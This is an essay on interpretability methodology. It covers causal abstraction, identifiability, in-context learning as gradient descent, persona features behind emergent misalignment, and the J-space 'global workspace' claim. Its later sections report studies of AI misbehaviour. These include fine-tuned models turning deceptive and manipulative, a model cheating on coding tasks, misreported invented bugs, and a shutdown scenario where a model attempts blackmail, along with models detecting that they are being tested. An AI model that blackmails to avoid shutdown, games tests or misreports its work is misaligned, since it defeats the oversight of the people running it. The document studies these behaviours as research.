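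| Inputs (x₁, x₂) | Intervention | Output according to the false explanation | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | None | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | Set h to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | None | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | Set h to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | None | 0 | 1 |

The first four rows cover every case in which the inputs are equal, and the false explanation is right in all of them. It meets the formal definition of a causal abstraction even though it has the wrong input as the cause, and the mistake shows up only in the last row.

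A commenter on the post proposed making the condition x₁ = x₂ part of the explanation. Models often learn mechanisms that work on nearly all their usual inputs but fail on specially constructed ones. An explanation of the usual case is still useful if it states the conditions under which it holds. The author replied that adding the condition makes the predictions correct but does not make the explanation a good one.

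They are talking about different claims. When the inputs are equal, "the output equals x₂" is true, but "x₂ causes the output" is still false, because it implies that changing x₂ alone would change the output. The formal test intervened only on h, so it never made that change. Researchers can often make such a change inside a language model by replacing the activations at only one token, even if no natural prompt produces the resulting combination. They then have to check that the altered activations are close enough to natural ones.

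Testing more inputs helps but never fully removes the difficulty. Another commenter pointed out that for any finite set of inputs, one can construct a second model that behaves identically on all of them but differently on another input. An explanation should therefore state the range of inputs, however large it is.

### Revising an explanation after it fails

An explanation can also fail a test and survive because its defenders blame an auxiliary assumption, and sometimes they are right. When Uranus strayed from its calculated path, astronomers kept Newton's theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where the planet should be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to that spot. He later proposed another unknown planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Nobody found Vulcan, and in 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity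 accounted for the orbit without it.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos called a revision progressive if it predicts something new and at least some of the new predictions come true. He called it degenerating if it only explains away the failure. By this standard, the planet Vulcan was a reasonable proposal at first because astronomers could use it to decide where to look, but it became a bad one when they found nothing there.

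Suppose a researcher claims to have found the variable that represents the U.S. state in a language model, tests swaps for all 50 states, and the model gives the wrong capital for eight. One possible revision restricts the claim to the other 42 states. It fits all the data but predicts nothing new. Another revision is that the swaps failed because the researcher took the values from prompts about towns the model can't place. This predicts that the model will also give wrong answers when asked directly which state those towns are in, and that swaps with better-known cities from the same eight states will succeed. If both predictions come true, the researcher has learned something about the model from the failure. If the model places all the towns correctly, the second revision is wrong.

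A judge can ask four things of a revision:

- Does it name the faulty assumption, and is there evidence of the fault apart from the failed test?
- Does it predict a result that the old version did not, and has anyone tested this on new data?
- Does it keep the successes of the old version?
- If it forbids less than before, do its authors admit this?

Mitchell's change to the direction of the protons does well by these questions, since the revised account forbade as much as the original.

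Paul Feyerabend objected that Lakatos's criterion has little force without a time limit, since a failing theory may later recover. This objection is weaker for neural networks, because anyone with the weights can repeat a swap far more quickly than an astronomer can search for a planet. Defenders who propose a new prediction therefore have little reason to leave it untested.

### Stating what the evidence leaves open

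In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) recommend that researchers borrow three terms from causal inference. The *estimand* is the exact quantity that would answer the question. The *intervention class* is the set of changes researchers may make to measure it. The *equivalence class* contains all the explanations that fit the evidence equally well.

For the swap from Texas to California, the estimand could be the share of prompts on which the answer changes to the new state's capital. The intervention class could be replacements along one direction, at one layer, with values from prompts about other cities. The equivalence class would then include an easily overlooked account, in which the direction carries the capital's name and the network has already finished the second step. This account and the one in which the direction carries the state both predict "Sacramento". To separate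 them, the researcher can make the same replacement in a prompt that asks for the state's largest city. If the direction carries the state, the answer should change from "Houston" to "Los Angeles".

Méloux and colleagues make a similar proposal in more mathematical form in their paper on dead salmons. They define an interpretability task by the questions asked about the network and how much each matters, the kinds of explanation considered, and a measure of error. The best explanation has the lowest average error over the questions, and the task is identifiable if only one explanation achieves it. If a network has two redundant routes, each sufficient for the behaviour, a circuit with either route alone can reproduce the output equally well, so measuring error on the output doesn't distinguish them. Asking a wider range of questions or considering fewer kinds of explanation can help, but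 the first takes more experiments and the second may exclude the true explanation. They also want researchers to report a set of explanations compatible with the data, as a clinical trial reports a confidence interval.

Joshi and colleagues think that many papers claim more than their evidence supports. They use a ladder of three kinds of question that comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. For refusals by a chatbot, the questions would be:

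| Kind of question | Example | What a positive answer doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do some activations predict refusal? | That the model uses them |
| Intervention | Does changing them produce refusals? | That they are the only mechanism, or will work against new attacks |
| Counterfactual | Would a certain change have made the model refuse this harmful request? | That the same change works for other requests |

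A pilot study compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. Roughly half of the claims allowed a stronger reading than the evidence supported. Typically, a paper wrote "encodes" after a patching experiment, or "the circuit" after finding one circuit. This figure counts possible misreadings, since the claims were classified largely by their verbs, and the study acknowledges that an author may use "encodes" merely by convention.

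Their treatment of counterfactuals is more debatable. They regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, as they are in medicine, where nobody can both give a patient a drug and withhold it. But a researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt with a changed activation and see what it does. It is harder to decide which activation corresponds to "the same request, recognised as harmful", and that is again a question about the alignment map.

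How much ambiguity is tolerable depends on the purpose. According to Joshi and colleagues, someone who only wants to sort activations into two classes can accept any linear remixing of the variables, because the classes remain separable. Steering may only require knowing the subspace that a group of related concepts shares, while editing a single fact requires locating its individual variable.

### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

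Even if several explanations fit a network, we can still ask whether it works in the same way as another network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a method for answering this without stating how either network works. Sun and Toneva treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other.

To approximate this, they make variants of each network by altering components that don't contribute to the behaviour, since such changes should leave the explanation as it was. They then compare internal representations. If two networks work differently, each should resemble its own variants more than it resembles the other network. If they work in the same way, its own variant should be the closer one only about half the time. Each round makes one comparison from each network's side, and the score after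 n rounds is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

where s is the number of comparisons in which the network's own variant was closer. With 100 rounds, there are 200 comparisons. If the network's own variant wins 110 of them, the congruity is 0.9, and if it wins 195, the congruity is 0.05.

Sun and Toneva first tested the method on transformers whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, turned them into transformers, and made 100 variants of each. Congruity was high between variants of the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms but only 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the score also reflected how similar the algorithms were.

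Sun and Toneva then used the task with John and Mary, for which earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and another in Pythia models. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This suggests that findings from a Pythia model with 160 million parameters could apply to one with 2.8 billion. Sun and Toneva can't explain why a few pairs of models from different families scored higher than expected.

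The comparison is more demanding than a single similarity score between two networks, because it uses the variants as a reference. But making the variants requires knowing which components don't matter. In the experiment with John and Mary, Sun and Toneva relied on published circuits for this, and if a behaviour has thousands of valid circuits, choosing another could produce different variants. A high score also doesn't identify the algorithm, because two networks might share the same long list of possible explanations.

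### Whether prediction and control are enough

Some researchers doubt that a unique explanation is worth pursuing. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is a tool for predicting and controlling a network, so having two that work is not a problem. In classical mechanics, for example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations start from different quantities but make identical predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient. In 2025 Neel Nanda and others proposed a pragmatic approach to interpretability, in which researchers choose measurable proxy tasks for an ultimate goal and judge their methods by performance on them.

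Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a stand-in task matters only if it will carry over to the goal. That requires ruling out explanations that would succeed on the stand-in but fail on the goal, which amounts to requiring identifiability. They cite methods that worked in the settings where researchers developed them but failed elsewhere. Edits to a model's knowledge stopped working when someone paraphrased the question, and probes built on sparse autoencoders did worse on data unlike their training data.

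The analogy with mechanics also applies to fewer cases than it seems to. The two formulations of mechanics agree on every possible experiment, but the two explanations of the small XOR network agreed only on ordinary runs and disagreed when someone swapped a neuron. If two explanations agree only on the experiments done so far, treating them as interchangeable assumes that no later use will depend on the difference.

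A pragmatist can accept all this, since predicting what a network does in new conditions is a practical aim. They need to choose between the remaining explanations only where those explanations disagree about something that users will do or encounter. Suppose that adding a direction to a chatbot's activations makes it refuse harmful requests, and that the direction could represent either harmfulness or the blunt phrasing common to the test prompts. A developer can use it to sort old transcripts of blunt requests without knowing which it represents, but someone who relies on it to stop politely worded attacks has to find out first, for instance by measuring the direction on polite harmful requests and blunt harmless ones.

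## Judging three broad explanations of language model behaviour

Researchers have proposed that language models learn from examples in a prompt by a form of gradient descent, that training on a narrow task makes them misbehave on many others by changing the character they play, and that they reason using a small shared workspace. Supporters of claims this broad can find favourable cases almost anywhere, so we need to know which results they would count as failures before we can judge the claims.

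### In-context learning as gradient descent

A language model can often solve a new case of a task after seeing a few solved examples in its prompt, although its weights stay the same. Researchers call this in-context learning. Networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which works out how the error depends on each weight and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (von Oswald et al., 2022) proposes that a transformer does something equivalent with the examples in its prompt during a single pass.

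Suppose that the prompt contains the pairs (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6) and asks which number goes with 4. A learner that predicts y = wx has to discover that w is 2. If it starts from w = 0, measures its error as half the sum of the squared differences, and takes one step with a learning rate of 0.05, it gets

w = 0.05 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4 + 3 × 6) = 1.4

and predicts 1.4 × 4 = 5.6. A simplified attention layer can reach the same prediction without calculating w. It multiplies the new x by the x of each example, which gives 4, 8 and 12, and uses these products to weight the y values:

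0.05 × (4 × 2 + 8 × 4 + 12 × 6) = 5.6

The layer can also replace each y with its remaining error (0.6, 1.2 and 1.8). A second layer that does the same sum with these errors adds 1.68. This raises the prediction to 7.28, which is exactly what a second step of gradient descent would give and is closer to the correct answer of 8.

The arithmetic proves that a transformer could learn this way. Von Oswald and colleagues trained attention-only transformers on simple regression tasks to test whether they would do so in practice, and reported strong evidence that training produces this construction. Deeper networks used an accelerated variant, which the researchers named GD++.

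The gradient descent explanation describes a mediating process in which the examples affect the answer through the remaining errors. It also implies that the stages are coupled, because each layer takes the same kind of step on whatever errors it receives. In the example, if a researcher sets the errors to zero after the first layer, the prediction should stay at 5.6. If the researcher doubles them, it should end at 8.96. If the second layer ignored the change, the network would not be doing gradient descent in this way, even if its answers were good.

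For regression tasks, the strongest rival to the gradient descent explanation comes from *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023), which argues that transformers use a second-order method. Such a method takes account of how the slope of the error changes as well as the slope itself. Both methods reach the same answer, so the test is how quickly they get there. If each step of gradient descent leaves 90 per cent of the error, 59 per cent remains after five steps. A second-order method that starts at 90 per cent and squares the remaining fraction at each step would leave about 3 per cent after five steps (0.9³² ≈ 0.03). If each layer takes one step, the two explanations predict very different errors in the middle of the network.

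This test is useless if gradient descent is defined too loosely. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) studies a version in which the network first multiplies the gradient by a matrix, called the preconditioner. In the example above, dividing the gradient by 14, the sum of the squared x values, gives w = 28/14 = 2 in one step. With many weights, multiplying by the right matrix also gives the exact solution in one step. This is Newton's method, the standard second-order method. "Preconditioned gradient descent" therefore includes the rival explanation, Newton's method, unless the preconditioner is restricted, so anyone who defends this explanation has to say which preconditioner the network uses.

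All this evidence comes from networks trained on regression problems, whereas the behaviour to be explained appears in models trained on text. Shen and colleagues, in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023), compared in-context learning with gradient descent in LLaMA-7B, an ordinary language model. Gradient descent on a whole batch is unaffected by the order of the examples, because it adds up all their contributions before each step, but a language model's in-context answers can depend on the order. The two procedures also changed the model's output probabilities in different ways.

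These results refute the simple claim that putting examples in the prompt has the same effect as fine-tuning the model on them, but they don't refute every version of it. The network might process the examples one at a time, in which case order would matter, or it might run gradient descent on a small internal model that has little to do with the weights Shen and colleagues updated. Either reply is reasonable if it comes with a prediction, such as which order should give the best answers.

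Theorists have since studied models closer to real transformers. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) suggests that transformers "may learn to classify in-context by kernel gradient descent", in which a similarity function replaces the plain products of x values. The "may" is appropriate, and classification from a few labelled points is still far from continuing a prompt in English.

The claim that "this attention-only network solves linear regression by gradient descent" is about as testable as a high-level explanation can be. The broader claim that "language models learn in context by gradient descent" is not yet as testable, because it doesn't specify what the internal model is, which error it reduces, or in which layers. A sharper version would specify these for one family of tasks, locate the remaining errors in the activations, and predict the result of changing them. The prompts should be short,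 because gradient descent, Newton's method and Bayesian inference (a further proposal) all produce nearly the same line when given enough examples.

### Personas and emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset. If the dataset contains examples of one narrow kind of bad conduct, such as writing insecure code, the model can begin to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. This is called emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes it to "misaligned persona" features. In the usual version of this explanation, a model learns to represent many kinds of character from its original training text. Harmful fine-tuning strengthens the features for bad characters, which then affect the model's answers on every subject.

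OpenAI's researchers observed the effect after training on incorrect answers in many domains, during reinforcement learning (training by reward) on reasoning models, and in models without safety training. One feature, which they interpret as a "toxic persona", was especially effective at controlling misalignment. Adding it made models more misaligned, and suppressing it made them less so. Its activity also distinguished misaligned models from aligned ones, sometimes before misalignment appeared in sampled answers.

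As a claim about mediation, the account says that fine-tuning changes broad behaviour through the persona features. The talk of characters adds coupled stages, in which one process settles on a character and general machinery for playing characters turns it into answers. If that is right, the second stage should also run when a researcher supplies the character by hand. The account rules out several results:

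- Restoring the persona features to their old strength leaves the broad misbehaviour as it was.
- Adding them to an aligned model has no more effect than adding random directions of the same size.
- Different harmful datasets produce the same broad misbehaviour through unrelated features.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for such features in four open-weight models, using sparse autoencoders to compare each model before and after harmful fine-tuning. Fine-tuning strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and assistant identity. Steering single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, and returned misaligned models to nearly their original rates of misalignment.

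The 62 per cent figure is a maximum, so it is better evidence of what the best feature can do than of what a typical one does. The repair also needs careful interpretation, because a strong push away from toxicity would probably make any harmful model more polite, whatever had made it harmful. The more informative intervention returns the features to exactly the strength they had before fine-tuning.

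Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for those most closely connected with the causal features, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. This fits the idea that the features come from fiction and similar text. Showing that these documents produced the features would require training a model without them.

A researcher who looks for features in a model that is already misaligned may find a symptom of the misalignment rather than its cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) avoids this by extracting a set of persona directions before any harmful training. This is the important improvement, because the later misbehaviour cannot influence which directions are chosen. The paper then tests whether the same directions are enough to produce the behaviour, compares each result with that from an equal number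 of random directions, and checks whether persona can be distinguished from style.

This explanation has at least two rivals. The simpler one is that the features promote harmful content directly, without involving a character. The other comes from *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which examines whether harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct and stable. The three explanations predict different results when the fine-tuned model plays various roles.

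| Test after harmful fine-tuning | New character for the assistant | Persona-model collapse | General push towards harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model to play a kind nurse and then a tyrant | The roles differ as much as before | The roles become more alike | Both roles become more harmful |
| Give the assistant a long personality questionnaire | Its answers fit one recognisable character | Its answers become inconsistent | Harmful answers increase, without the character's other traits |
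| Return the persona features to their old strength | The assistant recovers | The roles remain blurred | Harmful answers decrease |

The first and third accounts agree on much of the last row, the kind of test researchers have reported most often. The tests in the first two rows would distinguish them better. OpenAI's researchers also found that fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data, even data unrelated to alignment, could reverse the misalignment. This is easier to explain if the assistant merely changed character than if the model lost its ability to represent characters, because a little unrelated data would then have to restore that ability.

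*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes fine-tuning a model on harmful data while also training it to answer questionnaires in various roles as it did before, then testing it on new roles and questions. If the assistant still moved towards harmful characters while the roles stayed distinct, the change of character would not require collapse. If the assistant did not move towards them, the result would be ambiguous, because the additional training might have blocked the effect of the harmful data.

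The persona account is testable and has passed tests it could have failed, but most of those tests support the claim that certain features mediate the change more than the claim that the model enacts another character. Its proponents could sharpen it by naming the character in advance and predicting traits unrelated to harm, such as its sense of humour or what it says about its past. They should also say what restoring the old persona would do to the narrow behaviour, since the account currently allows two outcomes. If the model writes insecure code because it is playing a villain, the code should improve along with its other answers. If it learned to write insecure code separately, only the other answers should recover.

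### The global workspace

According to global workspace theory, many specialised processes in the human brain work separately and unconsciously, and a small amount of information enters a shared workspace that all of them can read. Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), claim that large language models have developed something similar. They write that models maintain "a privileged set of internal representations", which the models can report, control and reason with, on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing. Their claim is about function, and they take no position on whether models have experiences.

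To find these representations, they built a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each layer ℓ it averages the effect of a small change in the residual stream h on the final layer:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

The average runs over token positions t, positions t′ at or after t, and 1,000 prompts. Combining J(ℓ) with the step that turns the final layer into scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. On average, the direction for "spider" at layer ℓ makes the model more likely to output "spider" at the current position or a later one. The J-space contains all combinations of a small number of these directions, usually at most 25.

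The workspace claim combines a mediating process with coupled stages. The J-space is supposed to carry an intermediate result to the answer, and any process that reads from it should be able to use the result, whichever process wrote it. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the J-space carries the result, using questions with an unspoken intermediate step. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "8". When they replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, it answered "6". Across 50 such questions, the swap made the predicted answer the model's top answer in 70 per cent of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

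Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly, by a median of about 17 per cent of the network's depth. If the "spider" direction worked only because it already contained some "8", the two swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

A better control starts from representations found without the lens. On 90 questions, Gurnee and colleagues averaged activations to get a direction for the intermediate, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part accounted for about 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the much larger outside part did so in 28 per cent. This figure fell to 6 per cent when they also held the relevant J-space values at their normal level, so most of the outside part's influence passed through the J-space. This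 is the paper's best evidence for mediation, because the test holds the proposed intermediate fixed.

To test the second part of the claim, they replaced "France" with "China" in prompts about capitals, languages and continents, using the same swap for every question. Across 16 such functions of countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps (40 per cent) produced the right new answer. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101 (53 per cent). Swaps worked well for country names and badly for number words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside the workspace, or that the lens may represent them poorly. One could check the second suggestion by finding better number directions and repeating the swaps.

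They also predicted that some tasks would not need the workspace. In one experiment the model read a Spanish passage, and they swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space at the tokens of the question. When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in both tasks, so the tasks differed in how the model used it. However, the swap was not applied to the tokens of the passage, so the model may have used the J-space there to continue in Spanish. Repeating the swap at every token would test this.

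A similar experiment on line lengths provides weaker evidence than it seems to. Swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties changed the model's answer about the length of a line from "46" to "65", but did not change where the model broke lines in its own text. However, the lens showed no numbers during the line-breaking task, so there was almost nothing to swap, and the swap could hardly have had an effect there.

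### What a simpler account predicts

Anthropic invited outside researchers to respond, and published their replies as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). One reply is from Patrick Butlin and three co-authors, who study whether AI systems could be conscious. Butlin and colleagues separate three claims, each stronger than the one before:

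1. Some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning (a privileged set).
2. These representations form a unified stream, with common mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects.
3. The stream has the structure that global workspace theory describes, with separate modules and a broadcast to all of them.

They consider the evidence strong for the first claim and suggestive but inconclusive for the second. The third claim goes beyond what Gurnee and colleagues assert, since they acknowledge they have not shown separate modules.

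The most serious rival explanation accepts that there is a privileged set but denies that there is a stream. Butlin and colleagues point out that the J-lens selects directions based on their effect on later output. Such directions should also have large effects inside the network, even if each acts through a separate mechanism. The table compares this explanation with the eight signatures that Gurnee and colleagues tested.

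| Signature | Main finding | Does the simpler account also predict it? |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal report | Swapping a concept's J-space part brought the new word into the top five in 59% of trials, against 5% for the rest | Largely, since the lens selects directions that produce words |
| Control on request | "Orange" appeared in the lens when the model had to think of citrus fruit while copying a sentence | Partly, if the instruction prepares the model to mention fruit |
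| Internal reasoning | 61% of swaps inside the J-space worked, against 28% outside | Not from selection alone, because the intermediate and the answer are different words |
| Flexible use | One swap served several functions | Partly, since each function could read the word in its own way |
| Selectivity | The Spanish swap changed answers but not the continuation | Not obviously |
| Middle layers | Meaningful content appeared from about 38% to 92% of the depth | Partly, because the lens may fail far from the output |
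| Limited capacity | About 25 directions were active, with at most 10% of the variance | Unclear, because the lens sees only concepts with single-token names |
| Broadcast | MLP layers amplified J-lens directions about ten times as much as random ones | Largely, since directions with large effects are the ones selected |

The broadcast result therefore needs a control other than random directions, because they have little effect on anything and a comparison with them cannot show that the J-space is special. Researchers could compare J-lens directions with others that have an equally large average effect on the last layer but do not correspond to words. If MLP layers amplified both equally, the amplification would come from selecting directions with a large effect on the last layer.

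One experiment on the middle layers does not rely on the lens. Gurnee and colleagues mixed the embeddings of two country names in varying proportions and put the mixture into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the mixture. From about 38 per cent of the depth, they stayed close to those for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. Global workspace theory predicts such a sudden transition, called ignition. But the whole activation switched, and the J-space switched only somewhat faster. The result shows that something changes at this depth, but any process that settles ambiguous input would produce much the same pattern.

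The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop the theory, are more enthusiastic. They call the discovery a landmark, but note that the J-space seems to hold more than human working memory and that a transformer lacks the brain's recurrent loops. They also used the theory to propose new experiments, and Anthropic ran some of them. In one, the model read a passage that implied France and had to name either that country or a different one. Removing the "France" direction from early workspace layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but when it had to name a different country, it wrongly said "France" about five times as often. Under the simpler account, there is no reason to expect that removing a direction that promotes "France" would make the model say "France" more often. This is a single task, but a successful new prediction is stronger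 evidence than another resemblance to the brain.

### When is a task automatic?

Gurnee and colleagues' selectivity claim is that flexible tasks need the J-space and automatic ones do not, but they acknowledge that they cannot tell in advance which tasks are which. They even suggest defining "automatic" for language models as not depending on the J-space. No result could refute the claim under that definition, because any task the model could still do without the J-space would count as automatic, and any task it could no longer do would count as flexible.

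The word is already a problem in their largest test. They removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was likely to say next, and measured performance on 14 tasks. Performance barely changed on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification, judgements of grammar and finding an answer in a passage, but it fell sharply on multi-step reasoning, translation, summaries, sonnets and trivia questions. Anthropic's own summary lists "recalling simple facts" among the things the model can do without the J-space, yet many trivia questions ask for a simple fact.

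Most of these results also fit a rival explanation, that removing directions that promote words might well do more damage to tasks in which the model has to produce its own words than to tasks in which it chooses among answers or labels, or copies from a text. This does not explain the results on school mathematics problems, where the model did much better when it could write out its working than when it had to answer at once, even though writing out the working means producing more words. The workspace account predicts that result, because the model can then keep the intermediate steps in the text.

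The account also led to a training method. If silent reasoning uses representations of what the model could say, changing what it would say on reflection should change how it acts when nobody asks it to reflect. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on reflections that applied ethical principles. They then tested it without interruptions by giving it transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug and asking it for a progress report. Its average score fell from 0.25 before training to 0.07 after, on a scale from 0 (admits the invention) to 1 (presents it as real).

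Training on honest text might have this effect in many ways. But removing 176 directions for words about ethics and reflection brought the trained model's score back to 0.22, and left the untrained model's at 0.25. On a second test, which used role-plays with hidden deceptive instructions, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing 63 such directions raised it only to 0.23. Removing them also raised the untrained model's score to 0.48. The J-space seems to account for most of the improvement on the first test and part of it on the second.

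"A small set of word-like directions mediates many multi-step answers" is a specific claim that has survived good tests, at least in the models that Anthropic studied. In the *External commentary*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicates some of the findings on an open-weight model, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on another open model. "Language models have a global workspace" is less testable, because it is unclear which feature of global workspace theory, if missing from a model, would count against the claim. Its proponents could sharpen it by having other people classify a new set of tasks as automatic or flexible before anyone removes the J-space, predicting how much performance on the flexible tasks should fall, and including tasks that separate flexible reasoning from producing new words.

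### Psychological labels and severe tests

"Persona" and "workspace" are terms for describing minds, as are "belief" and "intention", which researchers also apply to states inside models. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that the usual way of justifying such words is too fragile. A researcher lists the marks of a belief, such as being usually true, cohering with other beliefs, occurring across topics and guiding behaviour, then finds an internal state with these marks and calls it a belief.

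Their main objection is that other mental states have the same marks. They use the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between belief and acceptance. A defence lawyer can accept that a client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it. Like belief, acceptance guides behaviour and has to be fairly coherent. But acceptance varies with the practical situation, whereas belief responds to evidence and stays much the same from one situation to another. Researchers who train a probe to separate true sentences from false ones vary neither the stakes nor the evidence, so they cannot tell whether the probe has found belief or acceptance.

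Friedman and Duede recommend starting from behaviour in many different settings, and testing it severely. They take the idea of a severe test from the philosopher Deborah Mayo, who holds that a hypothesis passes such a test only if it would almost certainly have failed had it been false. They base their recommendation on a debate in neuroscience. Researchers had studied how weakly electric fish respond to electrical signals that cover the whole body. They did not realise that prey produces narrower signals until they watched the fish hunt. When they used these narrower signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

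The history of the gradient-descent claim supports them. It did well on regression problems that researchers had designed for it, but ran into difficulty when Shen and colleagues compared behaviour in an ordinary language model. The warning about labels applies more directly to some readings of the J-space. When the model failed to stop thinking about something on request, the lens often showed "damn", which appeared in 82 per cent of trials, compared with 30 per cent before the model was trained as an assistant. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively call this a trace of metacognition, but concede that the instruction rather than the failure may have caused it.

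Their study of a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks has a similar problem. As the model began to answer an ordinary request for a program that checks credit card numbers, the lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". Gurnee and colleagues read this as deceptive intent. But the words were already prominent after the model trained on documents describing such cheating, before reinforcement learning rewarded it for cheating. The words might reflect what the model had read about coding tests more than what it was about to do. A severe test would compare this model with one trained on documents that describe the same cheating and condemn it.

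The best reply to Friedman and Duede is that a test's severity does not depend on whether it measures behaviour or internal states. Replacing "spider" with "ant" and predicting "6" is a severe test of the claim that the model works out the animal first, because few other accounts would predict that answer. Many behavioural tests are less severe. Friedman and Duede cite work in which invented answers read more like stories than true ones do. This correlation may help people spot answers that need checking, but true answers can also read like stories, and the correlation does not explain why models invent things.

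Behaviour can also mislead when a model recognises that it is in a test. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, an assistant discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, and in 71 per cent of them it stated in its reasoning that the situation was a test. After Gurnee and colleagues removed J-lens directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", that share fell to 3 per cent and the model attempted blackmail in 13 runs, though in most it still refused on ethical grounds. The first result alone would therefore have been too reassuring. Removing an equal number of unrelated directions would show how much of the change comes from disturbing the model.

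Friedman and Duede accept part of this reply. They acknowledge that models may behave differently when they detect observation, and they want to combine internal tools with behavioural tests. They disagree with interpretability researchers mainly about which should come first. For personas, the two kinds of test together could answer a question that neither has settled, which is whether a misaligned model's assistant has changed or is unchanged and playing a villain. When Sonnet 4.5 plays a character on request, the lens often shows "fictional" or "disclaimer" at the start of its turn, but not when the model answers as itself. Researchers could look for these words in a model with emergent misalignment, then tell it that the role-play is over and that real people will act on its advice. If the assistant is playing a villain, the lens should show the words and the model should drop the role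 when told. If the assistant has changed, neither should happen.
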